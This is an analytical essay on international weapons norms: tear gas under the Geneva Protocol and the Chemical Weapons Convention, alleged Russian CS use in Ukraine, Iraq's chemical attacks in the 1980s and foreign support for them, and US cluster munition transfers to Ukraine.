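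In 1969, the General Assembly declared in Resolution 2603 A that the Protocol banned any chemical agent used in international war for its "direct toxic effects on man, animals or plants". That covered both tear gas and herbicides. Eighty states voted for the resolution, only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it, and 36 abstained. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the number of abstentions made it hard to claim that all states already accepted this reading.

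Britain was among the countries that abstained. British forces had begun using CS in Northern Ireland in the summer of 1969, and in February 1970 the government announced that the Protocol did not cover CS because it was less harmful than the tear gases of 1930. This was a narrower reading of the ban than the one Britain had earlier urged other countries to adopt.

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons and said he would send the Protocol back to the Senate. His administration attached its understanding that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides, and the Senate's foreign relations committee refused to proceed on those terms. The deadlock lasted until President Gerald Ford offered to give up most of the disputed uses as a matter of policy, without conceding that the Protocol banned them. The Senate then approved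 the Protocol, and in April 1975 Ford issued Executive Order 11850.

The order renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation on American bases and around their immediate perimeters. It also renounced the first use of riot control agents, except "in defensive military modes to save lives", such as controlling rioting prisoners, dealing with attackers who use civilians as a screen, rescuing downed aircrew in remote places, and protecting convoys behind the lines. Any use in war also needed the president's advance approval. The exception for human shields was close to what officials had defended in 1965. The American government kept its argument, but the order no longer allowed the use that had most discredited it, which was driving enemy soldiers out of bunkers with these agents to shoot them.

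### A ban on tear gas "as a method of warfare"

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. The definition covers any chemical whose toxic effects can kill, harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals, and the ingredients for making it, unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds them in types and quantities that suit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and "law enforcement including domestic riot control".

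The treaty has a separate rule for tear gas and other riot control agents. It defines these as chemicals that are not on its lists of controlled substances and that quickly cause irritation or disabling effects which soon wear off. States parties may keep such agents for policing if they declare them, but they promise never to use them "as a method of warfare". The legality of a CS grenade therefore depends on how it is used. The treaty mentions herbicides only in its preamble, which recognises that other agreements already prohibit their use as a method of warfare.

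The negotiators did not define "method of warfare" or "law enforcement", and disputes soon followed. In 1994 President Bill Clinton told the Senate that, as other governments understood it, the ban covered even using tear gas to rescue aircrew or stop attackers hiding behind human shields, if enemy fighters were present. The Senate disagreed, and when it approved the treaty in 1997, it required the president to leave Executive Order 11850 in place. In early 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress that the rules on riot control agents put American forces in a "straitjacket". The remaining disagreement, over a few uses that might save civilians, is far narrower than the one over Vietnam.

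Russia tested the law enforcement exemption in October 2002, when Chechen gunmen held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Security forces pumped in an aerosol based on the opioid fentanyl to knock everyone out, then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Unlike tear gas, whose effects soon wear off, the agent stopped some people's breathing. But the treaty permits law enforcement in general, with riot control as one example, so Russia could argue that a hostage rescue qualified. Commanders also faced gunmen with explosives and had no safe alternative. In 2021 the treaty's member states decided, over Russia's opposition, that the exemption does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

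### CS in the trenches of Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees from The Hague. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine has accused Russian troops of dropping tear gas grenades from drones. *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* (2026), from Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, describes grenades filled with CS or an older tear gas, CN, which force soldiers out of their shelters. Executive Order 11850 gave up this use of tear gas.

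In May 2024 the organisation still called both sides' accusations "insufficiently substantiated", The Kyiv Independent reported. Ukraine then asked for technical help, which led to three visits and three reports.

In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found the tear gas CS in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. The OPCW's February 2025 report described CS or traces of it in every grenade collected from a second location, and in soil and plants where grenades had lain. In June 2025 the laboratories found CS in seven more samples, including the remains of a drone, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

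This evidence shows that CS was on the battlefield but not who put it there. For the first report, the inspectors checked that the chain of custody was intact and said they were not trying to identify the source. For the third, Ukraine already had the samples in its custody when it asked for help, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025).

Ukraine's own count is much larger than anything the inspectors could check:

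| When Ukraine or a partner gave the figure | Cases Ukraine had recorded |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | over 10,000 |
| March 2026 | over 12,500 |
| November 2026 | over 14,000 |

Ukraine links the growth to a new Russian grenade, the RG-Vo, which entered service at the end of 2023. If the figures are comparable, the monthly rate fell by more than half after March 2026, though the reason is unclear. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 cases.

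Western governments mostly repeat Ukraine's totals. For example, the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* cited more than 10,000 breaches in October 2025. Some governments have also drawn on their own intelligence. In July 2025 the Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russia was escalating its use of chemical weapons, and the Dutch defence minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to the weapons.

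The most serious allegation is that Russia has used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The United States made this accusation in May 2024, and Britain has made it too. Chloropicrin is on the treaty's lists, so it cannot count as a riot control agent, and using it on troops would breach the central ban on chemical weapons. The published laboratory results from Ukraine confirm CS but not chloropicrin, and the American and British governments have not released evidence for their claim that outsiders could test.

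Russia denies the allegations and, according to The Moscow Times (2025), says it no longer has a military chemical arsenal. This is a weak answer on tear gas, which any state party may legally own. It also fits badly with what some Russians have said. The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* reports that in May 2023 a Russian battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed to have dropped chemical grenades on Ukrainian soldiers.

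Russia makes accusations too. In July 2026 its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, said that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin munitions on 6 January and 17 April and had earlier mined and blown up tanks of ammonia and acids, according to the state broadcaster Vesti (2026). In November he said that Ukraine's sponsors were sending it chemical military supplies, the state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. No independent body has confirmed any of these claims. If the November claim were true, Western governments would be weakening the ban through a partner.

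That is not entirely Russia's fault. Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit in July 2025, and eight months later the two were still discussing legal and technical questions, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). By November, Moscow hoped for a visit in 2027, Izvestia (2026) reported. Inspectors have confirmed only Ukraine's evidence, but until they have samples from both sides, an observer can infer little from this about whether Ukraine has also used such weapons.

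### An investigation without an international verdict

In November 2026 Ukraine published the first investigation to attribute one of these attacks to Russian forces. It concerns the trench grenade from the first OPCW report, which fell near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), from the newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine, reports that investigators relied partly on footage from a pro-Russian Telegram channel and concluded that a small commercial drone had dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo on a border guards' observation post. According to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026), Tarabrin replied that the report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct channel.

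The OPCW found that Ukraine's procedures for handling evidence met OPCW standards, but it did not name a culprit. Its Director-General had said in March that member states had given his staff a standing task to identify perpetrators only in Syria, and would have to decide on any other country case by case. Britain disagrees and says existing mandates are enough. The Director-General was probably right about the text, since the 2018 decision he cited sets up arrangements for identifying perpetrators in Syria and only endorses the principle elsewhere. But his reading leaves Ukraine to investigate the country it is at war with.

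On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). The OPCW has 193 members, so fewer than a fifth joined the call. That same week, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the organisation's Executive Council, receiving 46 votes, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026). Some countries surely voted against Russia more because of the invasion than because of the gas.

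The evidence that Russian troops use CS as a weapon is strong, though there is no international verdict. If Ukraine's count is roughly right, the ban on tear gas in war has a serious compliance problem. The ban has not yet lost its authority, because Russia does not argue that it is wrong or that it doesn't cover CS. In the 1960s American officials admitted using tear gas and argued that it was legal. The Convention's wording makes that defence very hard for Russia, which instead denies the attacks. Because the treaty was rewritten, the dispute is now about what happened rather than what the ban covers, and inspectors could in principle settle it if governments let them.

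### How well the ban on lethal agents has held

The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that the whole norm against chemical weapons is eroding fast. It cites chemical attacks by the former Syrian government, North Korea's use of the nerve agent VX to kill its leader's half-brother in 2017, and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England in 2018. Iraq's use of lethal gas in the 1980s was another grave breach.

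Other states blamed the governments of Syria, Russia and North Korea for these breaches. All three denied responsibility, and none claimed a right to use such weapons. By July 2023, states had destroyed every declared stockpile, according to UNN's *The information is not sufficiently substantiated*, although undeclared weapons may remain. A norm can survive many violations, as Percy and Sandholtz would expect, but this one's survival did not protect the people whom Syrian forces gassed.

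In January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a pressurised cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in 2016. Ukraine, in its statement to the OPCW, identified the contents as chlorine, the gas used at Ypres. Under the Convention's wider definition, it makes no difference whether the cylinder is a projectile, or that chlorine has ordinary industrial uses.

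The following month, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in frogs. Epibatidine does not appear on the Convention's lists, but the Director-General said that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

A definition based on purpose is hard to evade by switching to a new device or poison, but it makes the same object lawful or unlawful depending on how its owner uses it. An inspector who finds CS grenades in a Russian depot has not necessarily found a violation, and one who finds a spent grenade in a trench still has to show who dropped it. Negotiators could have banned military forces from holding tear gas, which would have been easier to check, but they would have had to persuade armies that also guard prisoners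 and control crowds to give it up. The United States would probably have refused.

Each new text left a smaller loophole. Germany could argue that the 1899 wording allowed it to kill men with chlorine, while the United States could argue that the 1925 wording allowed tear gas and herbicides, but not lethal gas. The words "method of warfare" leave room mainly for arguments about rescues, prisoners and human shields. But tear gas that probably would not kill a soldier on its own can still get him killed by driving him out of a dugout and into the sights of another drone. Governments now trying to define human control over weapons face a similar choice. They can name particular machines, which engineers can design around, or describe a purpose or a role, which somebody then has to verify.

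## Iraq's chemical weapons, 1983–1988: outside support for a state that broke the norm

It was disputed whether the Geneva Protocol covered tear gas, but it clearly covered mustard gas and nerve agents, and both Iraq and Iran had joined it. Iraq still used these weapons against Iran for about five years, while governments that said they supported the ban lent it money, sold it equipment and told it where Iranian troops were.

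### What Iraq did

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and expected to win within days. By mid-1982 Iran had driven the Iraqi army back to the border and was sending waves of infantry, including unarmed boys, against it. President Saddam Hussein announced a withdrawal and called for a ceasefire. Iran's leaders chose to keep fighting to bring down his government, and Iraq looked for a weapon that would offset Iran's advantage in numbers.

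Iraq already had a chemical weapons programme. According to the Wilson Center's *Part II*, one of three articles on Iraqi records of the Iran–Iraq War, Egyptian scientists helped the Iraqis make rapid progress, and many Iraqi specialists held doctorates from a Soviet military academy. Egypt had itself used gas in Yemen in the 1960s and faced few consequences. Until 1984, Iraq could buy ingredients and equipment abroad without obstacles.

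American officials dated Iraq's first lethal chemical attack to October 1982. Iran complained to the United Nations in November 1983, and the following March the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent four specialists. They found that bombs dropped on Iranian positions had contained mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and the nerve agent tabun. In 1986 another UN team said outright that Iraqi forces were responsible. A year later the specialists found many civilian victims, including a four-year-old girl whom they saw less than two hours before she died. *Letter dated 30 July 2002* (2002), from the Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations, is partisan, but it quotes these UN reports at length.

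In the spring of 1988 Iraq began to combine gas with large offensives. It retook the al-Faw peninsula in April with the help of the nerve agent sarin, then used chemical weapons in three more offensives. According to CIA files reported by HuffPost (2013), between hundreds and thousands of Iranians died in each of the four attacks. Five days after the ceasefire took effect on 20 August, Iraq opened a new offensive against Kurdish rebels in northern Iraq. Two US Senate staff members, Galbraith and Van Hollen, found "overwhelming evidence" that it had used chemical weapons on Kurdish civilians there.

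### What Washington knew and what it supplied

US support for Iraq is the best documented, because the National Security Archive, a private research institute, obtained many of the government's cables and memos, which Battle (2003) collected in *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein*. In February 1982 the State Department took Iraq off its list of states that support terrorism. By October 1983 its officials were writing on the assumption that the United States would keep giving Iraq tactical intelligence.

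On 1 November 1983, officials told Secretary of State George Shultz that Iraq was using chemical weapons "almost daily". They said it had acquired the means to make them, presumably from Western firms and possibly from an American company's foreign subsidiary. Later that month, President Ronald Reagan signed a directive on the war that dealt with oil and military access to the Gulf but did not mention chemical weapons. His envoy Donald Rumsfeld visited Baghdad in December. According to detailed notes of his meeting with Saddam Hussein, Rumsfeld did not raise chemical weapons, though he told the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that they made it harder for Washington to help.

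In March 1984, the United States acted against Iraq's chemical weapons program while continuing to pursue closer relations with Iraq. Officials stopped 22,000 pounds of a chemical weapons ingredient at a New York airport, publicly condemned Iraq's use of gas, and tightened controls on such exports to Iraq and Iran. They also told Congress that they had not objected to the sale of 2,000 heavy trucks to Iraq. Asked whether the trucks were for military use, an official replied that "we presumed that this was Iraq's intention, and had not asked". A spokesperson told reporters that the finding about gas would not affect plans for closer relations. The administration kept pressing the government's export bank to lend to Iraq, and restored full diplomatic relations that November.

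The documents in Battle's collection show that American officials knew Iraq was using gas, and that the United States supported it with intelligence, credit and exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Nothing in the collection shows that the officials wanted Iraq to use gas or chose to supply the gas. Howard Teicher, a former White House aide, went further in a 1995 sworn statement, though this remains one insider's testimony. He said that the CIA's director had personally made sure Iraq received enough weapons, including cluster bombs, and that the agency had sent it military hardware through other countries.

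The sharpest dispute is over what American intelligence officers knew in 1988 when they gave Iraq the locations of Iranian forces. A *Foreign Policy* article, reprinted by The Gazette as *America helped Saddam Hussein as he gassed Iran, CIA files show* (2013), said they were "fully aware" that Iraq would attack those forces with gas. Rick Francona, an American officer who worked with Iraqi intelligence in Baghdad, denies this. In *Misquoted again*, Francona (2015) says the Americans knew about the mustard gas but thought Iraq had failed to make tabun, and learned that it had effective nerve agents only when he collected evidence at al-Faw. His account is hard to reconcile with the UN's finding of tabun four years earlier.

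Francona says the United States immediately stopped helping Iraq after seeing the evidence of sarin, while the administration reviewed its options. The administration decided that an Iranian victory would be worse, he went back to Baghdad, and Iraq used mustard gas and sarin in its next three offensives. Whatever American officials had known before al-Faw, by this account they were afterwards knowingly helping an army that attacked with nerve gas.

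The Soviet Union supplied far more of Iraq's weapons than the United States did, the Gulf monarchies lent it far more money, and West German firms sold it much of the equipment for its poison gas plants. Washington can look like Iraq's main backer because it has released so many of its papers. In November 1984 the State Department judged that some Western firms had knowingly helped the chemical weapons programme. Few people were ever tried for this. One was the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat, whom a court in The Hague convicted in 2005 of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq an ingredient of mustard gas.

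### How the Security Council avoided naming Iraq

In March 1984 Iran asked the UN's human rights commission to condemn Iraq. Washington told its delegate to seek votes for "no decision", and to abstain if that failed. Meanwhile, the Security Council was considering the specialists' report. On 29 March an Iraqi diplomat, Nizar Hamdoon, told the State Department that Iraq would prefer a statement by the Council's president to a resolution. He wanted the statement to recall earlier resolutions on the war, mention progress towards peace, and avoid naming any country as the user of gas.

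The UN Security Council issued a presidential statement the next day, based on a Dutch draft. The statement, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1984), condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming a user or a victim. A State Department official said it "contains all three elements Hamdoon wanted". A presidential statement needs every member's agreement and, unlike a resolution, cannot impose obligations.

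| Date | Form | User named | Victims named |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Statement | None | None |
| April 1985 | Statement | None | Iranian soldiers |
| February 1986 | Resolution 582 | None | None |
| March 1986 | Statement | Iraqi forces | Iranian forces |
| May 1987 | Statement | Iraqi forces | Iranian forces, civilians in Iran, Iraqi troops |
| July 1987 | Resolution 598 | None | None |
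| May 1988 | Resolution 612 | None | None |
| August 1988 | Resolution 620 | None | Iranians |

The UN Security Council did name Iraq, two years late, in its *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1986) and again in 1987, but never in a wartime resolution. Aziz complained that the 1986 statement lacked balance, and called gas one of the war's "secondary issues".

There was a case for caution in 1984, because the specialists had not said who dropped the bombs and Pérez de Cuéllar needed both governments to cooperate if he was to end the war. The American government, however, had already concluded that Iran's charges against Iraq were true. By May 1988 the case was much weaker, because the UN Security Council had named Iraq twice and the attacks had grown worse. Yet *Resolution 612* (1988) condemned the continued use of chemical weapons and called for strict export controls on the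 ingredients without naming a user, and the Council said that it expected "both sides" to refrain.

### Halabja and the charge against Iran

That resolution followed the war's worst attack on civilians. In mid-March 1988, Iranian troops and Kurdish guerrillas captured Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq. On 16 March, Iraqi aircraft began attacking it with gas, and people died in the street, in their cars and in the cellars where they had sheltered from ordinary bombs. A Kurdish researcher listed about 3,200 of the dead by name. Iranian officials put the death toll above 5,500.

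On 23 March a State Department spokesman said Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons, but that there were "indications" Iran might have fired chemical shells too. The same day the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that cyanogen chloride, a cyanide compound, had reportedly caused most of the casualties. The agency believed that Iraq had never used this compound and that Iran was interested in it. Some American officials and analysts later blamed Iran for most of the deaths.

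Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons researcher, examined the charge that Iran gassed Halabja in The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*. Doctors had seen what looked like cyanide poisoning, but he points out that a heavy dose of sarin produces similar signs, and that tabun gives off hydrogen cyanide when it burns or breaks down. Killing thousands with cyanide shells would have taken massed rocket launchers and a well-trained chemical force, and there is hardly any public evidence that Iran had such a force. Kurdish rebels later seized an Iraqi intelligence telex that referred to "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". The Wilson Center's *Part III* adds that the Iraqi military files captured in 2003 contain no claim that Iran gassed the town, although Saddam's officials had strong reason to record one.

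The charge was plausible partly because Iran did have some gas. Iraqi intelligence recorded six Iranian attacks with mustard gas and one with phosgene, a choking agent, between April 1987 and May 1988. Zanders is wary of these files, and UN specialists could not confirm the attacks. Iran has admitted making 24 tonnes of mustard agent but says it never loaded any into weapons. Iranian shells and bombs filled with mustard gas, found in Libya, contradict that claim. The phrase "both sides" may therefore have been literally true by May 1988, but it equated a handful of small attacks with a campaign that exposed an estimated 100,000 Iranians.

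The UN did little to correct the impression. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar declined to name a culprit after sending a single doctor, who could establish that his patients had been gassed but not by whom.

In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted for the first time that Iraq had used chemical weapons, but said that Iran had used them first. Iraq's own files show no Iranian use of anything stronger than tear gas before April 1987.

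### Whether an Iranian victory would have been worse

Iraq's supporters had a serious argument, and even someone who thought Saddam a murderer could reasonably have wanted his army to withstand Iran. Iran's leaders openly wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government and spread their revolution. They had held American diplomats hostage for more than a year, and their forces attacked neutral ships in the Gulf. If Iraq had collapsed, Iranian troops would have stood on the borders of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. From mid-1982, Iraq was also the side asking for a ceasefire.

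That reasoning supports keeping Iraq from defeat, but not keeping its name out of UN documents. Being named in a resolution would not have made Iraq lose the war, and its suppliers kept supplying it after the Council named it in 1986.

It is hard to say whether Iraq's backers could have made their help conditional. State Department officials believed that Iraq stopped using gas after a private American protest in November 1983 and resumed the following February. If they were right, pressure had some effect, although the pause may only have reflected a lull in the fighting. But a supplier that is unwilling to let its partner lose has little leverage over how the partner fights, and Iraq had little reason to believe a threat to withdraw aid. Reagan wrote on one memo that "An Iranian victory is unacceptable", as Nelson recounts in *Foreign Policy magazine says US 'helped Saddam as he gassed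 Iran'*.

The administration relied on this argument most directly in 1988, when it was weakest. Iraq had just retaken al-Faw in 36 hours and was on the offensive, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that July. American officials may not have known how close Iran was to exhaustion, but Iraq was clearly less likely to collapse than in 1984.

American officials had also known the likely consequences. The CIA warned in a 1984 paper, quoted by Nelson, that "apparent international tolerance" would make chemical attacks more frequent and a treaty harder to conclude. Iran had begun its own chemical weapons programme by then. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the following month the CIA's director said that Saddam had the largest chemical weapons programme in the Third World, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence on Iraq*. American soldiers then had to prepare to fight an army that their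 government had helped.

### Why some victims drew little response

Horschig and Tezcür (2021) argue in *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* that the world reacts more strongly when the victims are Western. European governments kept quiet when Spain gassed Moroccans in the 1920s, and the League of Nations' leading members did not punish Italy for gassing Ethiopians in the 1930s. After the 2018 nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in England, Western governments expelled dozens of Russian diplomats. In 2016, Amnesty International accused Sudan of using chemical weapons in Darfur, but no international investigation followed.

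The victims' identity explains only part of this pattern. Horschig and Tezcür concede that some of the Darfur evidence needed strengthening, and they overlook the two statements in which the Council named Iraq. The Iraqi case also suggests that the attacker's foreign partners matter. In 2017 and 2018 the United States launched missiles at Syrian government targets after chemical attacks on Syrians, who, like the Iranians, were not Western. The Syrian government was an American adversary, whereas Iraq in 1988 was a partner.

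Photographs of dead families in Halabja caused far more outrage abroad than years of attacks on Iranian soldiers had, yet Iraq faced almost no penalty. Publicity and the victims' innocence can evidently make people angrier about an attack without changing how their governments respond.

### Did silence license further use, or did the scandal strengthen the rule?

The order of events supports the view that silence encouraged Iraq. It moved from bombing soldiers to gassing civilians, and at each stage the UN Security Council condemned the attacks without punishing Iraq. In July 1988, weeks after Resolution 612, UN specialists found that chemical attacks were becoming more frequent. In *Resolution 620* (1988), adopted on 26 August, the Council promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons again. Iraq had begun its new offensive against the Kurds the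 day before, and the Council took no measures. The US Senate tried to impose sanctions, but the White House frustrated the attempt, according to The Nation's *Iraq and Poison Gas*.

Iraq's growing skill with chemical weapons would have produced some of the same escalation anyway. According to Zanders, Iraq took more than four years after its first large chemical attacks to integrate gas into its offensives. It is impossible to know how much earlier Iraq would have stopped under real pressure, because no one applied any for long.

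The other view is that the scandal led governments to write a better rule. Vice President George Bush presented an American draft of a complete ban in April 1984, weeks after the Council's first statement. In 1985 a group of mostly Western governments, now called the Australia Group, began coordinating export controls on chemical weapons ingredients. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to reaffirm the Geneva Protocol, though they did not name Iraq. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and states began signing it in January 1993, less than five years after the ceasefire.

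Iraq's attacks made the treaty more urgent, but other events also helped bring it about. The Cold War ended, and in 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to destroy most of their own stocks. Conference proceedings republished by The Trench (2018) credited the later war over Kuwait with pushing the negotiations to their conclusion. The war also turned Iraq from a partner into an enemy, so its former supporters no longer had anything to lose by condemning gas.

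Silence therefore explains more of what happened up to 1988, though the scandal partly explains the norm's recovery afterwards. That recovery fits Percy and Sandholtz's claim that norms outlast periods of poor compliance. It was easier because Iraq denied its attacks for most of the war and never argued that gas should be legal. But it came too late for the people of Halabja and depended on events that nobody in 1984 could have counted on.

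The Convention closed two gaps in the Protocol that had helped Iraq and its supporters. The Protocol covers only war, whereas states parties to the Convention promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", including against their own citizens. The Convention also has a clause, absent from the Protocol, that prohibits assistance "in any way". The American decision to resume sharing intelligence after al-Faw would have been very hard to defend under that clause, although officials could still have argued that they were helping Iraq to find Iranian troops and that Iraq chose the weapon.

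## Cluster munitions for Ukraine

Almost every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its ban on assistance covers most governments that might help someone use chemical weapons. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar ban, but the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Turkey never joined. When the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, the ban applied mainly to American allies whose territory the shells crossed.

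### The weapon and the 2008 convention

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Armies value the weapon because one shell can hit soldiers and vehicles across a wide area. It also hits any civilians there, and some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines. These duds still kill and maim people in Laos, more than 50 years after American aircraft stopped bombing the country. Phongsavath Manitong, quoted by Mines Action Canada (2026), lost an arm and his sight to one at 16 while walking home from school.

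The Convention on Cluster Munitions grew out of talks that Norway and other governments began in 2006. States adopted it in May 2008, and it took effect in August 2010. Its members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons "under any circumstances". They must also destroy their stocks within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten. By April 2026 the treaty had 112 states parties (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026), and another 12 had signed but not ratified it.

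The treaty defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. Such a weapon is exempt from the ban only if it carries fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and can destroy itself electronically and switch itself off.

The assistance clause is less clear. Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans. But several negotiating governments expected to fight alongside the United States, and Article 21 allows members to join military operations with non-members that might use cluster munitions. A member still may not use or transfer the weapons itself, or expressly ask for their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. It must also do its best to discourage non-members from using them. The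 United States stayed away from the talks, but leaked State Department cables described by Human Rights Watch (2024) show that it lobbied other governments about joint operations.

Members have disagreed about Article 21 ever since. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by campaigners for the ban, counts at least 38 members and signatories that say Article 21 does not excuse assistance with prohibited acts. Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain have supported the opposite view. The survey also counts at least 34 that say the treaty bans moving a non-member's cluster munitions across a member's territory, and seven that say it does not. These disputes over how the treaty applies have lasted more than fifteen years and look close to permanent.

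### Seven American transfers

On 7 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine 155-millimetre artillery shells filled with bomblets. By October 2024 it had announced at least six more transfers. Three of the seven were of artillery shells, and two were of ATACMS ballistic missiles, whose older version releases 950 bomblets. The administration did not specify the type of weapon in the other two, and it never disclosed how many weapons it sent.

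Since 2009, US law has barred exports of cluster munitions if more than 1% of their bomblets fail to explode. According to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026), Biden bypassed the export restrictions, which the Foreign Assistance Act allows if a president determines that the aid is vital to American security and notifies Congress. In July 2025, some members of Congress from both parties proposed an amendment to stop further transfers, but the House Armed Services Committee rejected it 42 to 15.

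Pentagon officials said fewer than 2.35% of the bomblets would fail, but that the test data was classified. The Cluster Munition Coalition cites historical failure rates of 6–14% for the same bomblets, and often higher rates on soft soil or in dense vegetation. One of the two shell types holds 88 bomblets, so the Pentagon's figure implies about two duds per shell, and the historical range implies five to twelve. The Pentagon may have had newer tests or chosen better batches, but outsiders cannot check. The Pentagon's own figure was more than twice the legal limit, so Biden needed the waiver either way.

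Some of the shells came from an American depot at Miesau in western Germany. In July 2024 the German broadcaster NDR reported that they had been crossing Germany and Poland for a year. Germany is a party to the treaty, though Poland is not. Germany says Article 21 does not excuse assistance, but it has not said that the treaty bans transit.

Germany had a reasonable defence, because the United States owned the shells and kept them at its own base. Under the treaty, a transfer involves a change of title and control "in addition to" physical movement, and Germany could argue that it never had either. But the Cluster Munition Coalition counts storing or transporting cluster munitions for a country outside the treaty as assistance. The United States had also removed its stocks from Norway and Britain in 2010, so Germany could have asked it to do the same. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier, who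 had signed the treaty as foreign minister in 2008, said in July 2023 that Germany was still right to oppose the weapons but could not block the United States.

### The argument over sending them

Ukraine was firing shells faster than its partners could make them, and the United States had counted more than six million cluster munitions in its stockpile in 2011. American officials justified sending cluster shells as a way to fill the gap until factories caught up. Running out of ammunition would also have harmed civilians, because Russian troops would probably have captured more towns.

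Russian forces had used cluster munitions since the first day of the full-scale invasion, and Ukraine's government had documented 5,974 cases by June 2025. Ukraine was also asking to fire them on its own territory, at an invading army that had already mined it, and would have to clear the duds itself. According to Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions*, Ukraine promised Washington in writing not to fire the shells in urban areas where civilians lived, and American officials said it had kept to those limits.

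This is a much better case than Iraq's backers had in the 1980s. Ukraine was resisting an invasion, and its use of cluster munitions broke no treaty it had joined. It did not deny using them, and said its forces followed the law of war.

The main objection is that duds stay dangerous long after a shortage ends. A government can accept that risk for its citizens, but the people who find the bomblets in 2050 will have had no say. The treaty's members wrote "under any circumstances" because almost any army that uses cluster munitions can claim to need them. The shortage also limited the transfers only loosely, since they went on for fifteen months and American officials were preparing to approve another in 2026.

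In February 2022 Jen Psaki, the White House press secretary, said that Russia's use of cluster and vacuum bombs, if the reports were true, would potentially be a war crime. Her statement is compatible with the later US transfers, because firing cluster shells at a trench is legally very different from firing them at a town. Other governments could still fairly ask whether the United States objected to the weapon or only to who was using it.

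The claim that Russia used cluster munitions first was accurate. Ukraine's forces also reportedly began using them in March 2022, more than a year before the American shells arrived. But the American transfers were not designed to make Russia stop. Officials tied the end of the transfers to shell production, so Russia could not have ended them by giving up its own cluster munitions. The United States had no legal need to call the transfers a reprisal, because it had never promised not to make them.

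### Whether a state outside the treaty can violate the norm

The disagreement over mines that Lesch and Marxsen described applies to cluster munitions too. Lawyers would say the United States cannot violate a ban it never accepted, while political scientists would say other governments expected it to show restraint anyway.

American policy before 2023 partly supports the second view. Congress had set the 1% limit, and in 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that exceeded it, though it dropped that promise in 2017. The Pentagon had last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, and the last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016. Military convenience explains some of this restraint, since duds also endanger advancing troops, but it does not explain why American officials wanted written assurances about where Ukraine would fire the shells.

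Leaders from more than 22 countries, including Britain, Canada, Germany and Spain, also expressed concern about the American decision. The United States had broken no treaty obligation, so their concern suggests that many of its closest partners thought countries outside the treaty should avoid cluster munitions too. Their objection was mild, however, and it did not stop the transfers.

### The consignment from Turkey

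Countries that buy American weapons usually need Washington's permission to pass them on. On 3 August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Turkey send old weapons to Ukraine. The notification, which the Congressional Record (2026) reproduces, lists 12 rocket launchers, 2,524 M26 rockets and 47,000 M509A1 artillery shells. A second notification covered 70 ATACMS missiles. The rockets, shells and missiles add up to 49,594 cluster munitions.

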